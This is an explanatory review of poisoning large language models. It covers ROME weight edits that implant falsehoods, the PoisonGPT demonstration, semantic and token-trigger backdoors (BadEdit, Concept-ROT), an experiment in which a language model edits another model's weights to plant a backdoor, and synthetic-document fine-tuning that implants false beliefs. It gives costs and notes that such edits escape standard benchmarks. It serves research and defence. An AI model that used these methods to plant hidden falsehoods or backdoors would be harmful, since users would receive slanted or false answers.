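# Poisoning large language models: implanted false facts and semantic backdoors

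## What it means to poison a language model, and who can do it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Poisoning a model means deliberately changing it, either directly or through its training data, so that it serves the poisoner's purpose while appearing normal. A poisoned model may state one chosen falsehood to everyone who asks, or it may change its behaviour only when a chosen subject comes up.

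Researchers took the word "poisoning" from earlier work on image classifiers, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), some authors mean only data poisoning, where the victim trains a model on tampered data. Others also include model poisoning, where the attacker interferes with the training itself and hands over a finished model.

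### Weights, training and what a model "knows"

A model consists mainly of weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. When a user types a question, the program combines it with the weights layer by layer, producing intermediate values called activations, which differ with each input. Everyone who runs a given copy of the model uses the same weights, so a poisoner who alters them reaches all of those users. Investigators can look for signs of poisoning in both the weights and the activations. For example, they can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations to detect a property such as whether the model treats a statement as true.

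Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a far smaller set of examples to make it a helpful assistant or adapt it to a task. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, considers both stages vulnerable to poisoning because developers scrape much of the pre-training text from a wide range of public sources and may collect fine-tuning data from large numbers of people.

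Fine-tuning also takes fewer resources than it once did, so altering a large model no longer requires the resources needed to build one. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the low-rank adapter, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter adds to it the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, so only about 65,000 numbers are trained. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method can cut the number of trained values by a factor of 10,000.

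Most of a model's facts come from pre-training, as *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) explains. Training adjusts the weights to make the training text as probable as possible:

P(text) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the tokens before it, and none measures whether the text is true. If the training text repeatedly names Berlin as the capital of Germany, "Berlin" becomes a likely continuation, and the same would happen with "Hamburg" if the text named Hamburg instead.

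Researchers have not settled whether this amounts to knowledge, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) finds no clear definition of the kind of knowledge a model might acquire. Many researchers rely on a fill-in test. In *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a model "masters" a fact if it correctly completes a sentence with the key word missing. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues object in *Defining Knowledge* (2024) that a model may complete one such sentence with Berlin and a paraphrase of it with Hamburg. They distinguish weak belief, in which a model assigns a statement high confidence relative to the alternatives, from strong belief, in which it must also believe whatever follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it. Four of the five philosophical definitions of knowledge they review require the statement to be true, so under those four a model can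 believe a planted falsehood but cannot know it.

The difference between weak and strong belief matters when judging experiments. A poisoner who changes how a model completes one sentence has changed a weak belief. To change a strong one, the poisoner must also change how the model responds to paraphrases and to questions about what follows from the fact. For example, a model that places a footballer at a Miami club should also place his home in Miami. Fierro and colleagues add that researchers who edit facts in models tend to choose the facts using the weak test but judge the edits by paraphrases, which is closer to the strong test. Two papers that both report a successful edit may therefore have shown quite different things.

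### A false fact and a hidden condition

An implanted fact is a false statement that a model presents as true to everyone who asks, because someone altered the model to do so. For example, a chatbot might tell every customer that a certain make of boiler won a national safety award that doesn't exist. A poisoner can do this by model editing, which makes a calculated update to a few weights without retraining, or by training the model further on text that assumes the award is real.

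A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition chosen by the poisoner, called the trigger. In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is the meaning of the input, however it is worded. For example, a chatbot might give sound advice about the home but become discouraging whenever heat pumps come up. It would do this even if the user never typed "heat pump" and instead asked about the box outside a neighbour's house that draws warmth from the air.

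The line between the two is not sharp. The invented award also surfaces only when somebody asks about it, so the question could be called a trigger. Fendley and colleagues use the term "identity trigger" for attacks in which the poisoner leaves the input unmodified, which fits both chatbots. In practice, they differ in how an investigator can detect them. The award is a single false claim, and anyone who asks the right question and checks the answer elsewhere will catch it. The slant against heat pumps is a pattern across many answers, each perhaps defensible by itself, and it shows only when someone compares answers on the topic with answers outside it.

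Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider a broad political slant fairly easy to detect, because evaluators can keep questioning the model on politically sensitive subjects until the slant shows. This assumes that evaluators know which subjects to raise. That is reasonable for a party line but much less so for one invented award, because evaluators could ask millions of questions without thinking to ask about it.

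### The formal definition

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, give the definition in terms of probability. A model M contains a semantic backdoor if there is a trigger function T and a set of target outputs Y such that

P(M(x) ∈ Y | T(x) = 1) ≫ P(M(x) ∈ Y | T(x) = 0)

Here x is the input and M(x) is the model's answer. The function T returns 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is the set of answers the poisoner wants. In words, the model is far more likely to give those answers when the trigger is present than when it is absent. If the chatbot discourages the user in 85 of 100 answers about heat pumps and in 4 of 100 answers about other heating, the left side is 0.85 and the right side is 0.04. The left side, measured on test questions, is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model behaves as the poisoner wanted.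 When the right side is small, the model appears normal on inputs without the trigger.

The inequality cannot establish poisoning by itself, because any sound model also satisfies it when, for example, it mentions flour far more often in answers to questions about bread. Min and colleagues add that the output must lean towards the target regardless of what the input calls for, and they describe the target as the attacker's choice. The two probabilities do not show whether either condition holds. To apply the first, an investigator needs some standard for how an unpoisoned model would have answered, ideally a clean reference model (a version of the same model known to be free of the poisoning).

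Intent is even harder to establish. Min and colleagues count a backdoor as semantic even when it arose accidentally from unbalanced training data. Their detector compares the answers of several models and flags both deliberate and accidental backdoors, which they concede are difficult to tell apart. An accidental slant may do users the same harm, but a slant counts as poisoning only if someone intended it, and testing outputs alone can at best show that the slant exists.

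Most earlier research used token triggers, which are particular words or symbols, usually rare ones, such as "QtMnT7" in Min and colleagues. Ordinary people never type that string, so the backdoor stays inactive until the poisoner, or someone acting for the poisoner, puts the string into the input. However, a defender can search training data and incoming questions for tokens that hardly ever occur. That search doesn't work when the trigger is a topic such as heat pumps, because people discuss it in common, varied words that also appear in plenty of harmless training text.

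Using a topic as the trigger also has a drawback for the poisoner. Ordinary users set off the backdoor every day without knowing it, which spreads the poisoner's message but gives many people the chance to notice. Banerjee and Aarne raise this problem in a hypothetical scenario about a coding model that plants flaws only in American software. They point out that if the trigger fires too often, the developer's own tests may expose it, and that a secret passphrase would be safer for the poisoner. A person's name can be either kind of trigger: it is a token trigger if the behaviour depends on the letters of the name, and a semantic trigger if the behaviour also appears when the user merely describes the person.

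### Where the term comes from

The term "semantic backdoor" goes back to work on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own devices and a central server averages their updates. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) used it for backdoors that produce the attacker's chosen output on unmodified inputs. Its image example is a classifier that labels all purple cars, or all cars with a racing stripe, as birds. Its text example is a keyboard program that suggests the attacker's word to complete certain sentences. The paper contrasts these with pixel-pattern backdoors, which work only if the attacker alters the digital image.

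The 2018 usage emphasised who has to act. An attacker who uses a pixel pattern as the trigger must tamper with the training and then with each input, whereas a purple car already occurs in the world, so only the training needs tampering. Work on language models kept this feature but shifted the emphasis to meaning. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, extended the idea to text generation with models that apply a chosen slant, or "spin", whenever the input contains a chosen trigger. Earlier backdoors had mostly made models give wrong outputs, such as a mistranslated word. The older usage continues in its original field of federated image models, where Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, use natural features such as sunglasses as triggers. They warn that a defence tested only against artificial patches may look stronger than it is.

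### Who can poison a model

There are three kinds of poisoner, who differ in how much they control. A model builder trains the model and controls the whole process. A redistributor alters an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and change, and publishes the altered copy, as happened with PoisonGPT. A data contributor is an outsider who can only place text where a model builder will collect it.

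| Poisoner | Controls | Must hide | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model builder | All training data, the training procedure, the finished weights and the published account of them | The purpose of the training and the behaviour that results | Users, outside evaluators and any staff who are not party to it |
| Redistributor | One copy's weights, any further training, and the description that accompanies the copy | The difference between the copy and the original | People who download it, the hosting site, and anyone who holds the original |
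| Data contributor | Some of the text that the builder may collect | The purpose of that text, and later its effect on the model | The builder's data filters and tests, then users |

Attackers who control training can implant a backdoor far more effectively than those who can only poison data. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised participants to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor when those participants could shape their own training, compared with 400 when they could only poison data. This ratio comes from federated learning with a small word predictor, so it does not transfer to today's language models, though control over training probably still gives attackers an advantage. A data contributor cannot tell whether the text will survive filtering, enter the training run or have the intended effect, and Banerjee and Aarne liken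 the method to "spray and pray".

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) point out that most earlier studies treated the model builder as the victim and kept the poisoned share of the data low, often at 5% or less, because an outside attacker has to avoid notice. A malicious builder does not have this constraint and could poison much or all of the data. In their own experiments, however, the "builder" fine-tunes an existing model and shares the result on Hugging Face, a site where people publish models. This is closer to what a redistributor does, so the experiments do not test a company that plants a backdoor from the start of pre-training. The difference matters for detection because anyone who suspects a redistributor can download the original model as a clean reference, while a builder who poisoned the model throughout its training may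 never have produced a clean version.

Insiders complicate the scheme because one person at a model builder can use much of the organisation's access without its consent. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two kinds of insider. Engineers and junior researchers handle the training pipeline, data and weights directly, and their work attracts less attention than an executive's decisions. Executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might catch them. *AI Integrity* rates an attack by insiders as moderately likely and one by a nation-state as more likely still, though a state may well recruit an insider to carry it out. These ratings are two analysts' judgements and are not based on a count of cases. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning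 conference, also lists an AI company executive among those whose interests a model might secretly serve.

Insiders can poison a model in ways that outsiders can't. Anyone can try to poison pre-training data, but fine-tuning data comes mostly from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoning at that stage as largely an insider's attack. The exception they allow is when a company trains on users' feedback, because outsiders could coax slanted answers out of the model and then rate them highly. They also worry that an attacker could train a poisoned version of the model separately and put it in place of the legitimate one. An audit of the official training data would find nothing wrong, because that data never contained the poison.

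### What does not count as poisoning

Models state falsehoods for many reasons other than poisoning. A hallucination is a false statement that nobody intended the model to make, such as an invented book title. Hallucinations often change when the user asks again, whereas a well-implanted false fact should stay the same. Consistency is only a rough guide, because a model may repeat a popular misconception just as consistently after learning it from unpoisoned training text.

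A system prompt contains instructions that the company running a chatbot places ahead of the user's question. If the company uses it to make the model praise one make of boiler, the answers will look much like those of a poisoned model, but the weights are unchanged and the slant disappears when the instruction is removed. A web search can have a similar effect when the program fetches a page containing false text and adds it to the input, and the model repeats it. Under NIST's classification, poisoning requires control of training data or of the model, while an attack through fetched pages requires control of the resources that the model reads at run time.

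OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, defines poisoning less strictly. The list has separate entries for prompt injection (smuggling instructions into the model's input), misinformation and weaknesses in retrieval. But LLM04 also counts tampering with embedding data (text converted into numbers) as poisoning, and it mentions prompt injection among its examples of poisoning attacks.

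Anyone with an open-weight model can check whether a behaviour comes from the weights by running the model without a system prompt or web search. If the behaviour remains, it comes from the weights, though someone may or may not have put it there on purpose. People who can reach a model only through a company's website cannot run this check, because they can't see the system prompt or, often, the fetched text. A false web page leaves the model unchanged when a chatbot only looks it up, but it becomes data poisoning if its author wrote it to be used in training and a builder collects it for the next training run.

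## Experiments that overwrite a fact directly in the weights

Researchers developed model editing to correct outdated or mistaken facts without retraining and to learn how models store facts, but model editing can also implant false facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, rank-one model editing (ROME).

### How a model recalls a fact

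GPT-type models consist of a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so earlier words can influence how later ones are processed. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Meng and colleagues wanted to know which parts, in which layers and at which words, supply the answer when a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

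Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same sentence. In the clean run, the researchers leave the sentence unchanged and record every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which obscures the subject and makes "Seattle" less likely. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore a single recorded activation, for one word in one layer, and let the model compute the rest. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information about the answer.

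Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 factual statements with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward part of the layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention part. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve what the model has stored about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies it to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer.

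### The calculation behind an edit

A feed-forward part contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the incoming activations into a list of numbers k. The second, W, multiplies k to give the output v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key and v as the value it retrieves. For example, the key for "Space Needle" retrieves a value that encodes the tower's properties, including its location. One matrix can hold many such pairs, but it reproduces most of them only approximately.

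To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes the key for the subject, k\*, and a new value, v\*, before changing any weights. It averages the keys that the subject's name produces after various short openings to get k\*, so that the edit doesn't depend on one particular sentence. It then searches for a value that makes "Paris" the likely answer while changing as little as possible how the model completes "Space Needle is a", which helps the model keep treating the subject as a tower.

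The last step replaces W with a new matrix W′ that returns v\* for k\* exactly and otherwise keeps the total squared error on the stored pairs as small as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the poisoner wants and the value the layer currently returns. The matrix C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys produced by a sample of ordinary text (Meng and colleagues used Wikipedia). C therefore reflects which kinds of key are common, and using its inverse, C⁻¹, reduces the edit's effect on them. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of the same row. This is called a rank-one matrix, hence the method's name. The denominator is a number that scales the update so that W′k\* equals v\* exactly.

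The formula also gives the effect on any other key k:

W′k − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × s, where s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

s is the share of the edit that reaches k. It equals 1 for the edited subject and 0 for a subject that the edit does not affect.

For example, let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that W returns every key unchanged, and let k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the denominator is 1. The update is then [[−1, 0], [1, 0]], where each inner bracket is a row, and adding it to the identity gives W′ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]. The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), because its share s is 0. The key (0.6, 0.8), which might stand for another tower in Seattle, used to return itself but now returns (0, 1.4), because 60% of the edit also applies to it.

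C offers some protection against such leaks. In the toy case, the identity matrix corresponds to a text sample in which (1, 0) and (0, 1) each occur once. Suppose the sample also contains (0.6, 0.8) nine times. C is then [[4.24, 4.32], [4.32, 6.76]], and the share of the edit that reaches (0.6, 0.8) falls from 0.6 to about 0.09. But the share for the rare key (0, 1) goes from zero to about −0.64, so the edit now pushes that key's output a long way in the opposite direction. The formula protects common subjects partly by letting edits disturb rare ones more. Keys in a real model have thousands of numbers, which makes collisions much easier to avoid, but closely related subjects still tend to have similar keys.

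### How well the first edits worked

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records they built for the purpose. Each record pairs a false statement with paraphrases of it and with neighbouring subjects, for which the original answer remains correct. On GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, an edit made the false answer more probable than the true one for 99.9% of the original statements and 99.1% of the paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the correct answer remained more probable in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the same single statement also implanted the falsehood, but it reduced the share of neighbouring subjects with the correct answer more probable to 10.3%. A calculated edit therefore disturbs neighbouring facts much less than brief retraining does, though the loss of about four points shows that the leak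 in the toy case also occurs in practice.

This scoring counts an edit as successful if the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one, even if it would produce neither. The false answer usually led by a wide margin, averaging 99.4 percentage points on GPT-J for the original statements and 74.1 for paraphrases. Rewording the question therefore weakened the falsehood but did not remove it.

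The edits also affected free-form text. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician" and invented the first vaccine. The edit did not make the model describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, in medical terms. Fifteen volunteers compared such passages with text from a model edited by a constrained form of fine-tuning. They more often judged ROME's text consistent with the implanted fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

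However, a ROME edit works in only one direction. A model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" as separate associations, so changing both takes two edits. A person who believed the first sentence would also accept the second. This was an early sign that models hold edited facts shallowly.

### PoisonGPT

In July 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security demonstrated in *PoisonGPT* how a redistributor could poison a model. They used ROME to edit GPT-J so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded the altered copy to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the research group that released the original.

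The demonstration probably deceived few people, if any. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), users downloaded the model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. The download page said that the account was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but did not mention the false fact. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice he thought the people who downloaded the model already knew about the edit.

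The look-alike name was the less important part of the attack. Huynh and Hardouin concede that it works only if a user makes a mistake, and that only EleutherAI's administrators can upload models under the group's real name. But a redistributor doesn't have to impersonate anyone, because people routinely publish modified models under their own names. *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can upload or download such models without verification.

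Huynh and Hardouin's main claim was that standard benchmarks could hardly detect the edit. They tested the original and poisoned models on one benchmark, ToxiGen, and found that accuracy differed by only 0.1%. But ToxiGen is a set of 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, made for hate speech research, and who landed on the moon has no bearing on that task. The two models would have scored about the same even if the edit had been crude enough for any history quiz to expose it. The result does suggest that the edit had not severely damaged the model, but that is a much weaker finding.

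The post also claims that the edited model answers accurately on every prompt except the target one, but it reports no test of related questions. The claim is doubtful because Meng and colleagues used the same method on the same model and found that edits also changed answers about neighbouring subjects. The edit may also have missed questions it was meant to affect. Huynh and Hardouin attached Gagarin's name to the phrase "first man who landed on the moon", and ROME edits work in one direction, so a question that began with Neil Armstrong might still have drawn the correct answer.

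Even so, their conclusion about benchmarks holds for a simpler reason. Most tests would contain no question about the edited fact. If a test of 1,000 questions had one, the edit could lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points, too little to stand out.

Mithril had a commercial reason to stress the danger, since its post advertised an upcoming product for proving a model's origin. A Hugging Face spokeswoman told Vice that the framing served as an advertisement but agreed that current ways of examining models can miss important aspects of their behaviour.

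### Editing attacks on aligned models

GPT-J was not trained as an assistant or for safety. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, tested whether edits also work on models trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They used five open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights, including Llama3-8b and two versions of Mistral. Some of the false claims concerned common knowledge, such as "Vaccines contain microchips". Others were "long-tail" claims in specialist vocabulary, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination".

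The study compared ROME with fine-tuning a single layer and with in-context editing. In-context editing only puts the false statement in the model's input, so, like a system prompt, it is not poisoning. It is still a useful comparison because it shows how readily a model repeats a claim in its prompt.

For each claim, Chen and colleagues asked a standard question, a paraphrase and a "portability" question, which tests whether the falsehood carries over to a related wording. For the vaccine claim, the portability question asked about "immunizations" instead. Averaging their results over the five models gives the following percentages of answers that matched the false claim:

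| Method | Type of claim | Standard question | Paraphrase | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Common knowledge | 73.6 | 48.6 | 50.4 |
| ROME | Long-tail | 65.2 | 47.6 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | Common knowledge | 60.2 | 44.6 | 48.6 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | Long-tail | 50.6 | 36.6 | 31.6 |
| In-context editing | Common knowledge | 92.2 | 76.8 | 84.8 |
| In-context editing | Long-tail | 88.6 | 82.8 | 53.4 |

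Chen and colleagues conclude that long-tail misinformation is harder to inject. The evidence is mixed on the standard question, where the long-tail score was lower in only 9 of the 15 combinations of method and model. On portability, it was lower in all 15. With ROME, obscure claims took hold almost as often as familiar ones but rarely carried over to a related wording. A poisoner may prefer obscure claims because few users can check them, but the falsehood may surface only when users refer to the subject much as the poisoner expected.

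Results also varied between models. On common-knowledge claims, ROME succeeded on the standard question 90% of the time with Llama3-8b but only 45% of the time with Alpaca-7b. Both figures are well below the near-perfect scores that Meng and colleagues reported, but Chen and colleagues used a harder test. They required the model's answer to match the false claim in meaning, while Meng and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers. The lower scores therefore don't show that newer models resist editing.

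Some edits affected far more than the claim they targeted. Chen and colleagues used ROME to implant a single stereotyped sentence about gender in Llama3-8b. Averaged over five such sentences, the share of biased answers to general questions about gender rose from 63.8% to 86.4%. The share for questions about race, which the sentences did not mention, rose from 29.6% to 51.1%. Supplying the same sentences in the input barely changed either figure, so the increases appear to come from altering the weights.

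This also complicates their claim that editing attacks are highly stealthy. They base it on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, where a single edit made almost no difference. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama3-8b scored 62.4% before editing, 61.1% after ROME edits that implanted misinformation, and 59.9% after edits that corrected the model's mistakes. The scores therefore did not distinguish malicious edits from helpful ones either. But the researchers' own bias questions clearly revealed the edits that implanted stereotypes. How stealthy an edit is therefore depends on whether the evaluator's tests cover anything it changed.

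### What repeated edits do to a model

Implanting more than one isolated claim requires more edits, which can damage the model. The number of edits a model can tolerate depends on the method. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) reports that MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can change up to 10,000 factual associations, measured by how well the model recalls the new facts. Researchers who tested models' other abilities found lower limits. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reports that most methods leave general abilities largely intact for the first few dozen edits, but that after thousands the model no longer retains even the edited facts.

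Other methods fail much sooner. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024), models edited with the MEND method deteriorated sharply after only 10 edits, and larger models generally deteriorated more than smaller ones after the same number of edits. The paper attributes the decline to a rise in the edited matrix's condition number, which measures how strongly a matrix can magnify small disturbances. This number grows with each edit, so the next edit disturbs the model more. A technique that limits this growth kept a model near its original performance after 100 MEMIT edits, though it could not exceed the limits of the underlying editing method.

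*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that a single edit can make a model's performance collapse across many tasks. When the researchers applied a series of these difficult edits, nearly every method they examined broke the model after a few. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) calls single destructive edits "disabling edits" and distinguishes their effect from the gradual decline that ordinary edits produce. A poisoner could easily notice a collapse and start again, since Yang and colleagues show that it affects perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

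Because of these side effects, editing suits falsehoods that need only a few edits, but not those that need many. An invented safety award for a boiler might need one edit, or a few to cover different ways of asking about it. A false history of a war would need changes to dates, people, places and consequences, each perhaps in both directions. Hundreds of edits could do enough damage to lower the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, which a single edit does not noticeably change.

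### From false facts to backdoors

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, adapted model editing to implant backdoors with token triggers, here rare words and short phrases. This differs from editing a fact because the trigger has to work in text on any subject.

Li and colleagues' main result was that BadEdit needed far fewer resources than conventional fine-tuning to implant a backdoor. It reached success rates close to 100% with 15 examples and about two minutes of computation, with little effect on other tasks. They tested it on text classification, fact-checking and the sentiment of conversational replies. As a baseline, they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to label any film review containing the trigger as negative. With 1,500 examples, the attack success rate was 97.4%, but the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell by about 26%. With only 15 examples, the success rate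 was 73.7% and the damage was nearly as great.

They also report that the backdoor survives later fine-tuning, which matters because people often adapt the models they download. This is partly because the trigger words hardly ever appear in ordinary training data, so further training has little chance to change how the model responds to them. A backdoor tied to a common topic would probably lack this protection, since new training data could easily include that topic. Weight edits can still use topics as triggers. In *Concept-ROT*, Grimes and colleagues (2025) made edits that respond to topics such as computer science or ancient civilizations.

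### Automated editing

All these methods required a specialist to decide where in the model to intervene and how to calculate the change. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, tested whether a language model could make those decisions itself. They gave DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive commercial model, a plain-English description of a backdoor, several hundred labelled reviews and a restricted set of tools for examining and changing another model's weights. DeepSeek Flash could not train the target model and was not told where to make the change.

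Liu and colleagues targeted three open-weight models with between 0.8 and 3 billion weights. The models labelled reviews as positive or negative, and the backdoor was meant to change "positive" to "negative" whenever a particular typographic symbol stood alone at a set point in the prompt. The researchers ran the experiment 18 times, with three attempts for each combination of model and review collection (films from IMDb or businesses from Yelp). After each attempt, they shut down the editing model and reloaded the altered weights to make sure that the behaviour came from the weights alone.

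All 18 attempts produced a working backdoor, with a mean attack success rate of 99.2%. Before editing, adding the symbol caused at most 5.1% of positive reviews to be classified as negative. The backdoors also worked on the review collection that the editing model had not seen, with a success rate of 97.6%. Each attempt took an average of 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and cost an average of $1.74 in fees.

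General abilities changed little. Average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests rose by 0.07 percentage points, and perplexity increased by 0.43%, far short of the collapse that Yang and colleagues describe. Scores on school mathematics problems fell by up to 1.7 points on average, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. In the worst attempt they fell by 6.25 points, which would have given anyone comparing that model with the original a reason to look more closely.

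The experiment is good evidence that implanting a backdoor now takes few resources and no longer requires an expert. It provides little evidence about semantic backdoors, because the trigger was a single symbol in a fixed position and the target behaviour was a choice between two labels, which is much simpler than slanting free text on a topic. Liu and colleagues tried only one editing model and did not run BadEdit or similar methods under the same conditions. The target models were also far smaller than leading commercial ones.

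Their checks on near misses suggest why a topic could be harder to use as a trigger than a symbol. In early versions of the edits, similar strings, such as the same symbol typed twice, also set off the behaviour, and errors on at least one of these strings rose by 25 to 55 percentage points. The editing model brought this increase below 4 points by testing and revising its changes. When it had worked only with the short Yelp reviews, however, the increase was 9 to 11 points on the longer IMDb reviews. The editing model can test its changes against a symbol's exact form, but even people find it hard to say exactly what a topic such as heat pumps includes.

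The smallest edit changed 6,144 of a model's 1.24 billion weights, or 0.0005%. Liu and colleagues warn that simple statistics about the weights would not reveal such a change. Someone who received the edited model from a redistributor and can obtain the original could still find all 6,144 changed weights by comparing the two files, but the comparison alone would not show what the changes do.

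## Experiments that train a model to believe something false

Further training on suitable text can implant a falsehood more thoroughly than model editing does. In synthetic document fine-tuning, one language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages, research papers and other documents that all take a false claim for granted. The target model then trains on them as if they were ordinary pre-training text.

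Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method of this kind in April 2025 as a tool for safety research. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, describe several uses. Researchers have given models hidden flaws to test whether auditors can find them, built honeypots (false situations designed to expose a misbehaving model), and replaced dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. A poisoner would also want a model that treats a chosen falsehood as true. A model builder could secretly mix such documents into its training data, and a redistributor could train an open-weight model on them.

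### Why varied documents work better than repetition

For each token in a training document, training pushes up that token's score in its context. The strength of the push is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the token. If a model gives "450" a probability of 0.02 after "Bake the cake at", the push is 0.98 at first. Repeating the sentence might soon raise p to 0.95 and shrink the push to 0.05, so further copies change little. By then the model may have learned only how to finish that sentence.

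A recipe, an oven manual and a bakery's safety notice each present the false claim about baking in a context where the model still assigns it a low probability, so training on each one continues to change the weights. Changing what the model has stored about baking helps it predict all three texts, whereas memorising a sentence from one doesn't help it predict the others.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing the number of prompts used to generate them. At the low end, every document was a paraphrase of one description of the false claim. Variety made little difference when the model was asked about the claim directly, but it greatly improved results on tests of whether the model applied the claim elsewhere. Paraphrases were enough to produce what Fierro and colleagues call a weak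 belief, but getting closer to a strong belief required variety.

The apparent credibility of the documents mattered much less. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them altogether, made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the most blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on plausible ones, although the model easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked about them. Implanting failed for every kind of claim only when the researchers trained the model on conversations with an explicit instruction to pretend that the claim was true. These results fit a training objective that ignores whether text is true. They also mean that developers can't rely on a model to discount dubious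 sources during training.

The method uses far more text than an edit does, but generating the full 40,000 documents for one claim cost only about $80. Models typically began to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and more documents helped implant the most blatant falsehoods.

### Twenty-four false facts

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A bare claim would leave those consequences unclear. For example, the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance doesn't specify whether the length of the year changes too.

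The researchers sorted the facts into four classes by how plausible the model would find them. Two of the classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. The table summarises the results of implanting the facts through documents. The last column comes from a separate experiment that used a smaller model and 20 false facts.

| Class | Number | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
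|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the cutoff | 5 | The Assad government crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Mostly held | Missed all |
| Events before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Flagged as false |
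| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F | Often gave way | Flagged as false |

The egregious class includes the claim about cakes, which is that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C), use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. It also includes claims that 2 + 2 gives different results in different places and that some honeybees break the sound barrier. The grouping is rough, and results for the whole class can hide large differences between individual claims.

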